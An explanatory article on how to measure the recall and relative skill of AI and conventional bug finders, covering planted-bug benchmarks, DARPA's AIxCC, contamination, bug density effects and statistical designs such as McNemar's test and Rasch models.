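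A third search gives some warning that the remaining bugs are harder to find than the first ones. If every bug were equally easy to find, each count would be the same fraction of the one before, so a fall from 50 to 9 would lead to a third count of 1.6. The third count in this pool is 4.5. The estimate also keeps rising, and by the fifth search it is nearly right, because almost all the bugs left are equally hard to find. But that estimate depends on the difference between 3.7 and 3.3 bugs, and no real count is precise enough to show it.

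In Kim and colleagues' test on Windows components, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's finds per million tokens fell from 10 to 7 to 2. Nobody fixed the bugs in between, but counting only new ones has much the same effect as fixing them. If we plot each count against the number of bugs found before it, the best straight line reaches zero at about 23 bugs. DeepSeek had already found 19, so it would seem to have only about 4 left to find.

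GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs in the same components. It found more of them in its third million tokens than it averaged per million over the first two, so extrapolating its curve gives no finite total. Someone with only DeepSeek's results could have concluded that the components were nearly clean.

A finder may also be unable to reach some bugs at any budget. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about fuzzers, which can't find bugs in code that their inputs never run. When such a fuzzer stops finding anything, it may have exhausted the code it can reach, which may be only part of the program. An AI finder that never considers a certain kind of mistake has the same problem even if it reads every line. Two AI tools had nothing more to report in curl in August 2026, when the code still had at least 27 vulnerabilities that later searches found.

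A flat curve is still a good reason to stop paying for a particular finder. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* discusses ending a search once it reaches fewer than, say, 10 new branches every 15 minutes, and predicting when that will happen. A similar rule could work for bugs per million tokens. It would have been sensible to stop DeepSeek after its third million tokens and spend the rest of the budget on Sol.

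## What do tests on known bugs measure?

To measure a finder's recall directly, testers need to know how many bugs the code contains, and for most real code nobody knows. They can instead use code with a list of known bugs and measure recall on that list, without estimating how many other bugs the code contains.

Testers can plant bugs in a program, or they can take an old version of a program and list the bugs that people have since found in it. Either way, recall on these bugs is a good guide to recall on other bugs only if both sets are about equally hard to find.

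### Planted bugs

Mills, who proposed planting bugs in 1972, wanted to use them to estimate the number of natural ones. If testers plant S bugs, and a finder catches s of those along with n natural bugs, the estimated number of natural bugs is

N = n × S / s

Suppose testers plant 20 bugs, and the finder catches 16 of them along with 12 natural bugs. Its recall on the planted bugs is 80%, so the 12 should be 80% of the natural bugs. That would make 15 natural bugs in total, with 3 left to find. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula again, with planted bugs in place of banded frogs.

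If the planted bugs are easier to find than the natural ones, the estimate of how many natural bugs remain is too low. If the tool finds 80% of the planted bugs but only 40% of the natural ones, the 12 natural bugs it found are out of about 30, which leaves 18 unfound instead of 3.

Planting bugs by hand is slow, so researchers automated it. LAVA, a tool from 2016, runs a program on a sample input and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts memory whenever those parts have a certain value. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, most of them from LAVA, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found none of the 50 natural vulnerabilities with CVEs that were also in the programs.

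The database SQLite and the network tool tcpdump had 46 of those 50. The fuzzers found 83 of the 132 bugs planted in the same two programs, or 63%. Mills's formula would therefore have given an estimate of 0 × 132 / 83 = 0 natural bugs.

Bundt and colleagues trace the difference to where the bugs are. LAVA puts its bugs in code that an ordinary input already reaches, while natural bugs tend to be far from that code. Many LAVA bugs also depend on a single fixed value, which a fuzzer can copy from the program into its inputs. Bugs from later versions of LAVA were harder to find, but still significantly easier than natural ones.

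Even when bugs are planted, the total number of bugs to find may be wrong. In one image decoder, LAVA planted 97 bugs in code that no earlier input had reached, and the fuzzers found one. Those bugs came without inputs that trigger them, so some may be impossible to trigger, and missing those shouldn't count against a finder.

Magma, a later collection for testing fuzzers, puts real bugs from a program's past back into a newer version. People have to do this by hand, so the collection is fairly small.

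### DARPA's contest

The best-known test of AI finders on planted bugs is the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the semifinal in August 2024, the competing systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities, according to DARPA (2024). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the number of challenges as 59, so the systems found 37%. A year later, the seven finalists found 54 of 63, or 86%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first miscounted the total as 70, which would have made the finalists' rate 77%.

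The rise from 37% to 86% doesn't show how much the systems improved, because the bugs were different. The organisers deliberately made some of the bugs in the final easy. For example, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that they meant most of the bugs in the network analyser Wireshark to test whether systems could fix bugs and recognise duplicates. The 86% is also the combined recall of seven systems, not the recall of any one system.

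Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same bugs, which gives a baseline:

| Language | Planted bugs | Found by the fuzzer | Missed by the fuzzer but found by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The teams found 22 of the 29 bugs the fuzzer missed (76%), even though the fuzzer had the advantage of running only on entry points that led to a bug. For someone who already runs a fuzzer, the 76% is more useful than the 86%, and it shows that the AI systems added a lot, especially in Java.

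Some systems missed bugs because they broke down. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through the contest, and another crashed after finding more than 1,200 inputs that triggered one bug. It is fair to count these failures against the systems, since a good bug finder has to be reliable, but they are weak evidence of how well the models find bugs.

Mills's formula gives too low an estimate for the final. The teams found 18 real vulnerabilities and 54 of the 63 planted ones, so the formula estimates 18 × 63 / 54 = 21 real ones, which would leave only three undiscovered in more than two dozen programs. One of those programs was curl, and the curl project has since published dozens of vulnerabilities, including one that dates from 2001. The rules explain part of the gap, because two thirds of the challenges pointed the systems at a recent change instead of the whole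 program. Still, the planted bugs must have been much easier to find than most of the real ones.

Stenberg's description of the six bugs planted in curl, in *AIxCC curl details* (2025), supports this. Three were nearly the same mistake, using a null pointer, in code for network protocols that the organisers had made up. Another copied a web server's header into a 64-byte buffer without checking the header's length. Stenberg found the six bugs "rather straight forward" and suspected that many modern tools would catch them. He added that he hadn't looked much at the bugs in other projects, which might have been harder.

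Three of the six bugs are near-copies, so a finder either recognises the mistake and finds all three or misses all three. The six therefore carry less information than six unrelated bugs would. One of the five curl challenges had no planted bug, which puzzled Stenberg. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers planted no bugs in eight challenges so that the systems could look for real ones.

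### Bugs from the past

Tests on old bugs use programmers' real mistakes, so they avoid the problem of invented protocols. CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, has 1,507 tasks built from past vulnerabilities in open-source projects. In its main setting, an AI agent receives the source code and a description of the vulnerability, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

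A test that describes a known bug to the agent measures whether it can reproduce the bug, which is a different skill from finding it. People sometimes confuse the two. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), for example, calls its results in this setting "vulnerability discovery performance". *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that CyberGym's four levels differ only in how much information the agent gets. A CyberGym score therefore means little unless the level is reported with it.

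Scoring can be wrong even for reproduction. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) questions whether a passing input always triggers the bug in the description. The test checks only that the vulnerable and fixed versions behave differently, and they may differ in more ways than the fix for that bug. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark with 920 tasks, is closer to real bug finding because the agent has to identify the vulnerability itself before triggering and fixing it.

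PROBE, the test by Paina and colleagues, goes further and asks for every bug in a whole repository. They took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and went through the 13,254 changes that developers made over the next 18 months. Language models picked out the changes that fixed bugs and checked whether each bug was already in the January version. This left 2,457 bugs. Ten models then searched the January code in the same harness, without internet access or the later history. Six of the results show the range:

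| Model and reasoning effort | Recall | Bugs reported | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 20.8% | 8,285 | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 17.3% | 6,636 | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 15.9% | 8,372 | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 15.2% | 5,019 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 7.9% | 3,472 | $421 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 5.3% | 2,027 | $8 |

Luna's recall more than tripled when it was allowed to reason for longer, so a single recall figure for Luna would be misleading. Across all the runs, those that reported more bugs mostly had higher recall.

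The list has errors. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of its bugs by hand and rejected 12. If 12% of the whole list is wrong, and no finder gets credit for the wrong entries, a perfect finder would score only 88%, and Sol's true recall is about 23.6%. The ranking would stay the same.

### Could other models find what Mythos found?

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos or that very probably came from it. The bugs were in the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux and in the video software FFmpeg. Each model got the file containing the bug (two files for FreeBSD) and made three attempts per bug, for 54 attempts in all.

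| Model, as labelled | Attempts that found the right bug | Different target bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 2 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | 1 of 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 |

The label "Claude Opus 4.7" is probably wrong. The paper gives the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. So the result shouldn't count as evidence about Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.5 may lead partly because it is a much newer model.

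The test is also very small, with 18 attempts spread over six bugs. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, three times on one FreeBSD bug and twice on one FFmpeg bug. Three failures on a bug don't show that a model can't find it, because a model with a 63% chance of finding it on each attempt would still miss it three times in a row about 5% of the time.

The six bugs are on the list because Mythos found them (or, in the less certain cases, probably found them), so it would score 100% however many other bugs it missed. Its score therefore doesn't show that it is far better than these models. GPT-5.5 would also score 100% on a list of its own best finds. The searches differed too. Anthropic's was larger, with many parallel workers, while David and Gervais allowed 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt. David and Gervais say their results don't refute Anthropic's claims.

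### How much do hints help?

Giving a model the right file removes a large part of the search. Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, measured how much such hints help. Their benchmark has 4,068 past bugs in 100 repositories, and an agent has to find and fix as many as it can. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7%. On 20 of the repositories, they repeated the test with different hints:

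| What the agent received | Fixed by GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed by GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to change | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| The original bug reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |

With bug reports, Sol fixed almost 16 times as many bugs as without hints. It can fix most of these bugs once somebody describes them, so most of its failures without hints come from not finding them. If finding a bug and fixing it are independent, Sol found roughly 4.8/75.3, or 6%, of the bugs without hints. This estimate is rough because bugs that are easy to find may also be easy to fix.

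*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents Active-SWE, a benchmark that gives the agent the files that the original fix changed, but no bug report. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fixed the known bugs in 20% of tasks. In a separate test, the open model GLM-5.2 fixed 15% when given only the right files, 10% when given 20 extra files and 2.5% when it had to search the whole repository.

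The 20% from Active-SWE and the 4.7% from SWE-sweep therefore don't show that Claude is better than Sol, because much of the difference could come from the hint. Results without hints are a better guide to how a finder would do on an unfamiliar program, where nobody will point out the right file.

### Real bugs that are not on the list

In PROBE, no model had a precision above 8.1%, so at least 91.9% of each model's reports matched nothing on the list of known bugs. Most of these unmatched reports described real bugs. A panel of AI judges, which had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports it examined. Paina and colleagues graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of those on which both reached a conclusion.

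The precision is low because the list stops after 18 months, while maintainers go on fixing old bugs for years. Even a perfect finder that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix over five to ten years would have a precision of 26% to 47%. Precision against a list of past fixes is therefore close to useless as a measure of false alarms.

A score based only on a list of known bugs can also make a good finder look bad, because it ignores valid bugs that aren't on the list. In Active-SWE, GPT-5.5 fixed 18.5% of the known bugs and Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 20%. But when Li and colleagues had experts examine the other bugs the models had revealed, they found that 90% of GPT-5.5's valid bugs weren't on the list, compared with 52% of Claude's.

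Something similar happened in the Mythos test. Two of the six bugs were in the same FFmpeg file, and GPT-5.5 found one of them when it was supposed to find the other. David and Gervais sensibly counted the attempt as a failure but recorded the find separately. The models also proposed dozens of other bugs in the files. We can't tell how many false alarms the models would raise in clean code, because every file in the test had a known bug.

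### Who made the list?

Bugs missing from the list don't necessarily distort recall, which gives it an advantage over precision. If the list were a random sample of all the bugs in the code, recall on the list would be a fair estimate of recall on all of them. But no list of past bugs is a random sample, because it includes only bugs that somebody could find.

PROBE shows how much a model's score depends on where the list of known bugs comes from. At medium effort, Luna found 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. When Paina and colleagues compared its repeated runs on the same code, one run found 57% of what another had reported. Neither figure measures Luna's recall on all the bugs in the code.

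The agents' reports and the maintainers' fixes contain different mixes of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the reports but 10% of the fixes. Missing code to handle a type of input that the program should support made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. This may be because an agent reading code is more likely to notice a suspicious formula than a missing feature that users would notice.

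A list of bugs found with old tools favours finders that resemble those tools. If the list is the 50 bugs that the original finder caught in the example pool, an identical finder has a recall of 82% and the specialist in hard bugs only 14%. Their true recalls on the whole pool are 50% and 30%, so the test makes a gap of less than twofold look almost sixfold.

CyberGym-E2E draws on vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, so it lists only bugs that a fuzzer could find. A flaw like the missing password check in GlobaLeaks would be very unlikely to appear on the list, and a finder gets no credit for being good at finding such flaws. Lieret and colleagues kept a bug only if three language models agreed that a reader could recognise it from the repository alone, which removed 40% of the candidates. This makes the test fairer, since nobody can find a bug without knowing what the program should do. However,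 a score of 4.7% is then a share of the more recognisable bugs, and the share of all bugs could be lower.

### Has the model seen the answers?

Language models learn from public text, which can include bug reports and fixes. If a model has seen the fix for a bug, it may remember the answer instead of finding the bug. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model remembers a fifth of the bugs on a list and can find 10% of the others. Its measured recall is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, almost three times its recall on the bugs it doesn't remember.

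Capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems to retrieve a secret text, provide some evidence that published solutions inflate scores. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites a test called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of old challenges but only 6.3% of those in live contests, though the live challenges may have been harder. In the same test, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its answers came from published solutions. Cutting off the internet stops agents from looking up solutions, but a model may still have learned them in training.

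Planted bugs avoid the problem if they are new. The AIxCC organisers wrote most of theirs by hand for this reason, according to Zhang and colleagues. Testers therefore have to choose between invented bugs, which tend to be too easy, and real ones, which may already be in the training data. Stenberg had heard that the original idea for AIxCC was to put old CVEs back into the code. That would have made the planted bugs in curl more realistic, but the fixes for those CVEs have been public for years.

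For old bugs, testers can look for signs of contamination by comparing a model's results on bugs fixed before and after its training data ends. A model that relies on memory should do better on the earlier ones. Paina and colleagues found that none of their models did. This is reassuring for the models whose training data ended partway through the 18 months. But the test can't rule out contamination in GLM 5.3 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came out after the last fixes and have no published cut-off date. If the training data for one of them included all the fixes, memory could help it as much on the later bugs as on the earlier ones.

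Those three also did well for their price, with recalls of 15% to 16%. There is no evidence that they cheated, but their results are less trustworthy than the others' until somebody tests them on newer bugs.

### Recall falls when a file has more bugs

Even a perfect list wouldn't give a recall that holds everywhere, because recall can depend on how many bugs there are. *Beyond Single Bugs* tested this by having one language model, Qwen2.5-32B, plant one, three, five or nine flaws in each of thousands of source files. Five models then had to name every type of flaw in a file. The results for C files show the best and the worst of the five at nine flaws per file:

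| Flaws per file | Llama-3.3-70B: recall | Llama: flaws found per file | Qwen2.5-32B: recall | Qwen: flaws found per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 70% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 24% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 21% | 1.1 |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 15% | 1.3 |

When the code contained nine times as many flaws, Llama found only about four times as many, and Qwen not quite twice as many. The models rarely named a wrong type of flaw, so they seem to have stopped too early rather than guessed badly.

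Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues followed this up in *MultiVulnBench* with 20,000 files in four programming languages, some with no planted flaws. Mistral-3.2-24B produced a complete and correct list of flaws for 95.8% of JavaScript files with one flaw, but for only 5.2% of those with nine. The need to get nine flaws right instead of one explains only part of this drop. If Mistral had kept its 95.8% success rate on each flaw, and its hits were independent, it would have completed about 68% of the nine-flaw files.

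These results have three limitations. The models in the earlier test were Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama-3.3, Mistral-Small-3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, all far behind the agents of late 2026. They read each file only once, while an agent can reread it. If Qwen sometimes planted only six flaws when told to plant nine, measured recall would fall even if the finders' skill stayed the same.

The pattern also varied by language. In Python, Llama's recall rose from 51% with one flaw to 59% with nine, while recall for the two Qwen models and GPT-4o-mini changed by only a few points. Mistral's Python results match its C results to four decimal places, so one set was presumably copied by mistake. Gupta and colleagues add that some groups of files contained too many flaws of the same type, which inflated the scores.

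Newer models show a similar decline, but in less controlled tests. Active-SWE has simple tasks, usually with one known bug, and hard tasks that combine two fixes. Li and colleagues tested six models on the full set, and all six located a smaller share of the code that needed fixing in the hard tasks than in the simple ones. For Kimi-K2.6, the share fell from 17.8% to 10.4%. The hard tasks also came from larger programs, so the extra bug may not be the only reason for the decline.

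In SWE-sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 14.9% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 25 known bugs, but 2.2% in those with 75 or more. At those rates, it would fix about two bugs whether a repository had 15 or 100, as we would expect from an agent that fixes a couple of bugs and then stops. But Sol's score also fell with repository size, from 13.4% below 100,000 lines of code to 1.2% above 500,000. Since larger repositories tend to have more bugs, we can't separate the effect of bug count from the effect of size using these figures.

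If recall does fall as bugs become denser, we can't treat a finder's catch probability as a fixed measure of its skill. Expected yield still equals the number of bugs times the average catch probability, but changing the first now also changes the second. Suppose testers measure Llama's recall on files with one flaw each and get 94%. They then run it on 100 files that, unknown to them, have nine flaws each. It finds about 417 of the 900 flaws, and dividing by 0.94 gives an estimate of only about 440.

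Bug density also affects comparisons between finders. On C files with one flaw, Llama's recall is 1.3 times Qwen2.5-32B's, but on files with nine it is 3.2 times as high. Each ratio compares the models on the same bugs, so both are fair, but a tester who used only one would get a very different idea of how much better Llama is. Testing at several densities would show the difference. A trial can also use old snapshots of code to give every finder the same bugs, but the snapshots would need to cover both buggy and fairly clean code.

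Planting bugs can change what the testers are trying to measure. If a finder tends to stop after three or four finds, nine planted bugs in a file may keep it from reaching the natural ones. Fixing bugs would have the opposite effect. Once the maintainers fix the obvious bugs in a file, the same finder may report others that it hadn't reported before, so its second search could do better than the example pool predicts.

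## How can a trial separate skill from the number of bugs left?

Testers don't need to know how many bugs a program contains if every finder searches the same program. Suppose target j contains N_j undiscovered bugs and finder i catches each of them with probability p_i, so its expected yield is N_j × p_i. If finders A and B both search target j, the ratio of their expected yields is

(N_j × p_A) / (N_j × p_B) = p_A / p_B

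When two finders are compared on the same target, the number of bugs cancels out, so a finder that is ten times as good as the other scores ten times as high on any target.

In what statisticians call a crossed trial, every finder searches every target. Few evaluations come close to this design. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of research on AI security agents, found that 36% of papers compared their agent with conventional tools, and only 28% compared it with another agent system.

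### Choosing and freezing the code

Testers should publish the list of targets before anyone runs a finder on them. Otherwise they can quietly drop the projects where their favourite finder did badly. The list should include projects that have been searched by very different amounts, such as some that nobody has ever fuzzed and some that OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed for years. The difference needs to be large because records of past searches are only a rough guide to how many bugs are left.

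Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, tested one AI finder on eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and WordPress, chosen for popularity, variety of programming languages and exposure to outside input. This is a sensible way to show that a tool works on real software. But because they used a single finder and didn't group the projects by how heavily they had already been searched, a low yield on one project could mean either that few bugs were left or that the finder was weak.

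Testers can also do the earlier searching themselves. They run a baseline finder on one of two copies of a project and fix everything it reports. The copies then differ only in how much they have been searched, and the testers know exactly what searching was done.

Every finder should get the same frozen snapshot of the code, because in live code a bug that one finder reports can be fixed before another finder looks. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, with BigSleep, an AI agent. Google runs both on new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli usually starts on a change within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day, so developers may fix a bug before BigSleep reaches it. The two tools' reports from April to September 2026 overlapped by 25%. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated overlap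 was about 60%. Groß warns that production figures, such as the 25%, tend to understate the overlap.

Testers can protect users while the trial runs on a frozen snapshot by reporting serious bugs to the maintainers at once, so that they can fix the live version. The finders should have no internet access, because those that run later could otherwise look up the fixes.

### Harness and budget

A trial that compares models should run them all in the same harness. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* describes a test of 17 configurations on one kind of flaw, in which a user can open somebody else's records by changing an identifier in a request. Claude Opus 5 came first on recall, with 38.2%, and Mythos came fifteenth, with 13.9%. But Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's security harness, and Semgrep found that the harness affected results more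 than the model did. Mythos may be worse at finding these flaws, or its harness may have lowered its score. Running every model in every harness would separate the two explanations, but outsiders can do this only with models they can use outside the developer's harness.

A more elaborate harness isn't necessarily better. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find bugs in a program's logic, and the simplest ones worked best.

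A trial can give models equal limits on tool calls, tokens and time without giving them equal budgets in dollars. David and Gervais set the same limits for three models in their test on six bugs linked to Mythos. Each model made 18 attempts, which cost about $61 for GPT-5.5, $88 for the Claude model and $3.50 for Kimi K2. Kimi found none of the target bugs, but it could have made more than 300 attempts for the price of GPT-5.5's 18. With even a 1% chance of success per attempt, it would probably have succeeded at least once.

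Plotting bugs found against cost is therefore better than comparing finders at a single budget. Suppose a new finder catches each easy bug in the example pool with probability 0.9, like the original finder, but catches each hard one with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. One run of the new finder finds 70 bugs and one run of the original finds 50, but five independent runs of the original also find about 70. If a run of the new finder costs ten times as much as a run of the original, the original finds more bugs for the same money.

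The cost has to include the runs that found nothing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search of the operating system OpenBSD that took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious bug cost less than $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

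### Repeated runs

*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a trial that shows why each finder needs several runs. The security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three open-source projects, using the same harness and validation. After removing repeats and false positives, Echo had 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

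Three runs of a single model could produce the same overlap that Echo found, so the overlap doesn't show that the models are good at different things. Suppose there were 288 issues, and each model found each issue with a chance of one in six, independently of the others. On average, 100 issues would turn up in only one model's results, 20 in two and 1.3 in all three, which is almost exactly what Echo found. To tell luck from real differences between models, we need to know how much two runs of the same model overlap.

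### Confirming and matching the reports

Reviewers shouldn't know which finder produced each report. Rewriting every report in a common format helps, because a model's writing style can identify it. Hiding the finder's own verdict also helps. Carlini and colleagues report that expert reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 cases. That's reassuring, but if the reviewers could see the model's rating, it may have influenced theirs.

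An automatic detector can do much of the checking for memory-safety bugs, and it applies the same test to every finder. Logic bugs rarely cause failures that automatic tools detect, as Anthropic notes, so someone has to judge whether the program is behaving as it should.

The rules for counting also need to be in place before the results come in. In the V8 comparison, the leader changes twice depending on what Groß counts:

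| What Groß counted | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities with a fix, leaving out marked duplicates | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep's lead in the first row includes many configuration problems that barely affect security. Fuzzilli's lead in the second includes many duplicates, because the reporting system sometimes filed one bug twice when the crashes looked slightly different. The last row comes closest to matching by root cause, because it counts only cases where a developer fixed something.

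### A few planted bugs

A finder that reports nothing on a heavily searched target may have searched it well, or it may have failed on the first file. Planted bugs help distinguish these cases. If the finder catches eight of ten planted bugs and no natural ones, we know it was working. If it misses all ten, finding no natural bugs is little evidence that the code is clean.

A finder's score on planted bugs, such as eight out of ten, isn't an estimate of its recall on natural bugs. The planted bugs should also go in a separate copy of the snapshot. Otherwise, a finder that stops early might find the planted bugs and stop before it reaches the natural ones.

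### The answer depends on which bugs are left

The ratio p_A / p_B is the same on every target only if each finder is as likely to catch one bug as another. The table shows expected yields for the example pool, where bugs differ in difficulty. It covers the original finder, the new finder and the specialist from earlier sections, which catches a tenth of the easy bugs and half of the hard ones.

| State of the pool | Original | New | New ÷ original | Specialist |
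|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never searched | 50 | 70 | 1.4 | 30 |
| After one pass of the original, with fixes | 9 | 27 | 3.0 | 23 |
| After three passes | 3.7 | 18.3 | 5.0 | 18.2 |

The finders are the same in every row, but the new finder's uplift over the original grows from 40% to fivefold, and both figures are correct. The ranking can also change. The specialist finds 30 bugs to the original's 50 on unsearched code, but about 18 to the original's 4 on code that the original has searched three times.

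A single uplift figure is therefore incomplete without a description of the bugs it applies to. The best solution is to report uplift separately for easy and hard bugs. Testers can't see a bug's difficulty, but they can estimate it by running the original finder three extra times on the same snapshot. They then compare new runs of both finders on the bugs that all three extra runs missed. In the example pool, the expected result is 18.3 to 3.7, the same as in the table's last row. This gives testers a result for heavily searched code without anyone fixing a bug.

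The extra runs used to identify hard bugs must be separate from the runs in the comparison. Otherwise, the original finder would score zero on the "hard" bugs by definition, because those would be the bugs it missed in the run being scored. These bugs are also hard only for the original finder, so testers who want to know how a finder would do on well-fuzzed code should use a fuzzer for the extra runs.

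### Bugs that only one finder caught

The simplest way to compare two finders on the same bugs is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Let b be the number of bugs that only finder A caught and c the number that only finder B caught. If the finders are equally good, each of these bugs is as likely to be on one list as on the other. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

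and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

In the unsearched example pool, the new finder catches an average of 27 bugs that the original misses, and the original catches an average of 7 that the new finder misses. The statistic is 20²/34, or 11.8, which is strong evidence that the new finder is better. After three passes, the averages are 16.4 and 1.8, and the statistic is 11.7. The evidence is almost as strong with far fewer bugs because the earlier passes removed mostly easy ones, which both finders catch equally well and which add only noise to the comparison.

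BigSleep's lead over Fuzzilli, 45 to 37, is much weaker evidence. If the 25% overlap is a share of all distinct vulnerabilities found, both tools found about 16, BigSleep alone found 29 and Fuzzilli alone found 21. Two equally good tools would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The formula leaves out bugs that neither finder caught, so the test doesn't require knowing how many there are. For the same reason, it can't show how much the finders differ in recall. If one finder catches 20 more bugs than the other, its recall is 20 percentage points higher if the code has 100 bugs, but only 2 points higher if it has 1,000.

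The test also treats bugs as independent, so near-copies of one bug should count as one. A run that fails halfway also violates this assumption, because it misses many bugs at once. Repeating the runs and checking whether the same finder wins each time guards against this.

### A skill for each finder and a difficulty for each bug

Item-response models come from educational testing, where students answer questions of varying difficulty. Here the finders are the students and the bugs are the questions. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, finder i has skill θ_i, bug k has difficulty d_k, and the probability p that the finder catches the bug follows

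ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_i − d_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of catching the bug. If the original finder's skill is set to 0, its 0.9 chance of catching an easy bug gives the easy bugs a difficulty of −2.2, and its 0.1 chance of catching a hard one gives the hard bugs a difficulty of 2.2. A finder with a skill of 2.2 would then catch half of the hard bugs and 99% of the easy ones. It would find about 1.5 times as many bugs as the original in the unsearched pool and five times as many in the pool left after three passes. The model is useful because skill stays the same when the mix of bugs changes. The new finder's skill is 2.2 in both pools, so its odds of catching any given bug are nine times the original's.

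McNemar's test is closely related to the Rasch model. It compares b, the number of bugs only A finds, with c, the number only B finds. Under the Rasch model, b/c estimates the ratio of A's odds of finding a bug to B's, however hard the bugs are. For the new finder and the original, b/c is 22.5/2.5 = 9 among the hard bugs but 4.5/4.5 = 1 among the easy ones. If the ratio were 9 for the easy bugs too, the new finder would catch 99% of them, but it catches only 90%. The new finder therefore doesn't fit the model and needs separate skills for easy and hard bugs.

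Real finders probably need several skills too. The security research firm SRLabs ran four models on the same two codebases. Claude did best at reasoning about a program's overall design, GLM-5 at following data through the code, and Gemma4 at spotting suspicious lines within a few files. When two finders have different strengths, a single skill score for each depends mostly on how many bugs of each kind the trial contains.

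With an item-response model, the finders don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. Anthropic uses one to combine benchmark results into a general capability score for each of its models. The system card for Mythos 5.1 (a public report on the model's abilities and risks) lists scores of 162.0 for Mythos 5.1, 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5, apparently based on 46, 64 and 97 benchmarks respectively. The 95% intervals are about ten points wide and overlap almost completely, so the order of the three could easily be wrong. The scale has no natural zero, so Anthropic fixes it by giving an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a score of 130. A trial of bug finders could fix its scale in the same way with a baseline finder that is run every time.

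Bugs that no finder catches don't help show which finder is better. In David and Gervais's trial, four of the six tasks had no successes, so 36 of the 54 attempts showed only that those bugs were hard to find under the trial's limits. David and Gervais knew that those bugs existed, but in a search for new bugs, the ones that no finder catches are missing from the data. Fitting the model as though the list of bugs were complete makes every finder look better than it is.

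We can compare finders without knowing how hard each bug is if we look at which finders caught it, given how many did. The difficulty then cancels out, as in McNemar's test. Estimating recall is harder, because we have to assume how many very hard bugs there are for each easier one, and we can't check that assumption using the bugs that were found. The finder with more skill on those bugs also might not do better on the rest.

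### Counts with a term for each target

Many evaluators publish only the number of bugs each finder found on each target, which isn't enough for the methods above. A count regression can still use these numbers. For finder i on target j, it sets

ln(expected yield) = a_j + b_i

The term a_j accounts for everything about the target that affects all finders equally, including its number of bugs. The model assumes that the uplift of A over B, e^(b_A − b_B), is the same on every target.

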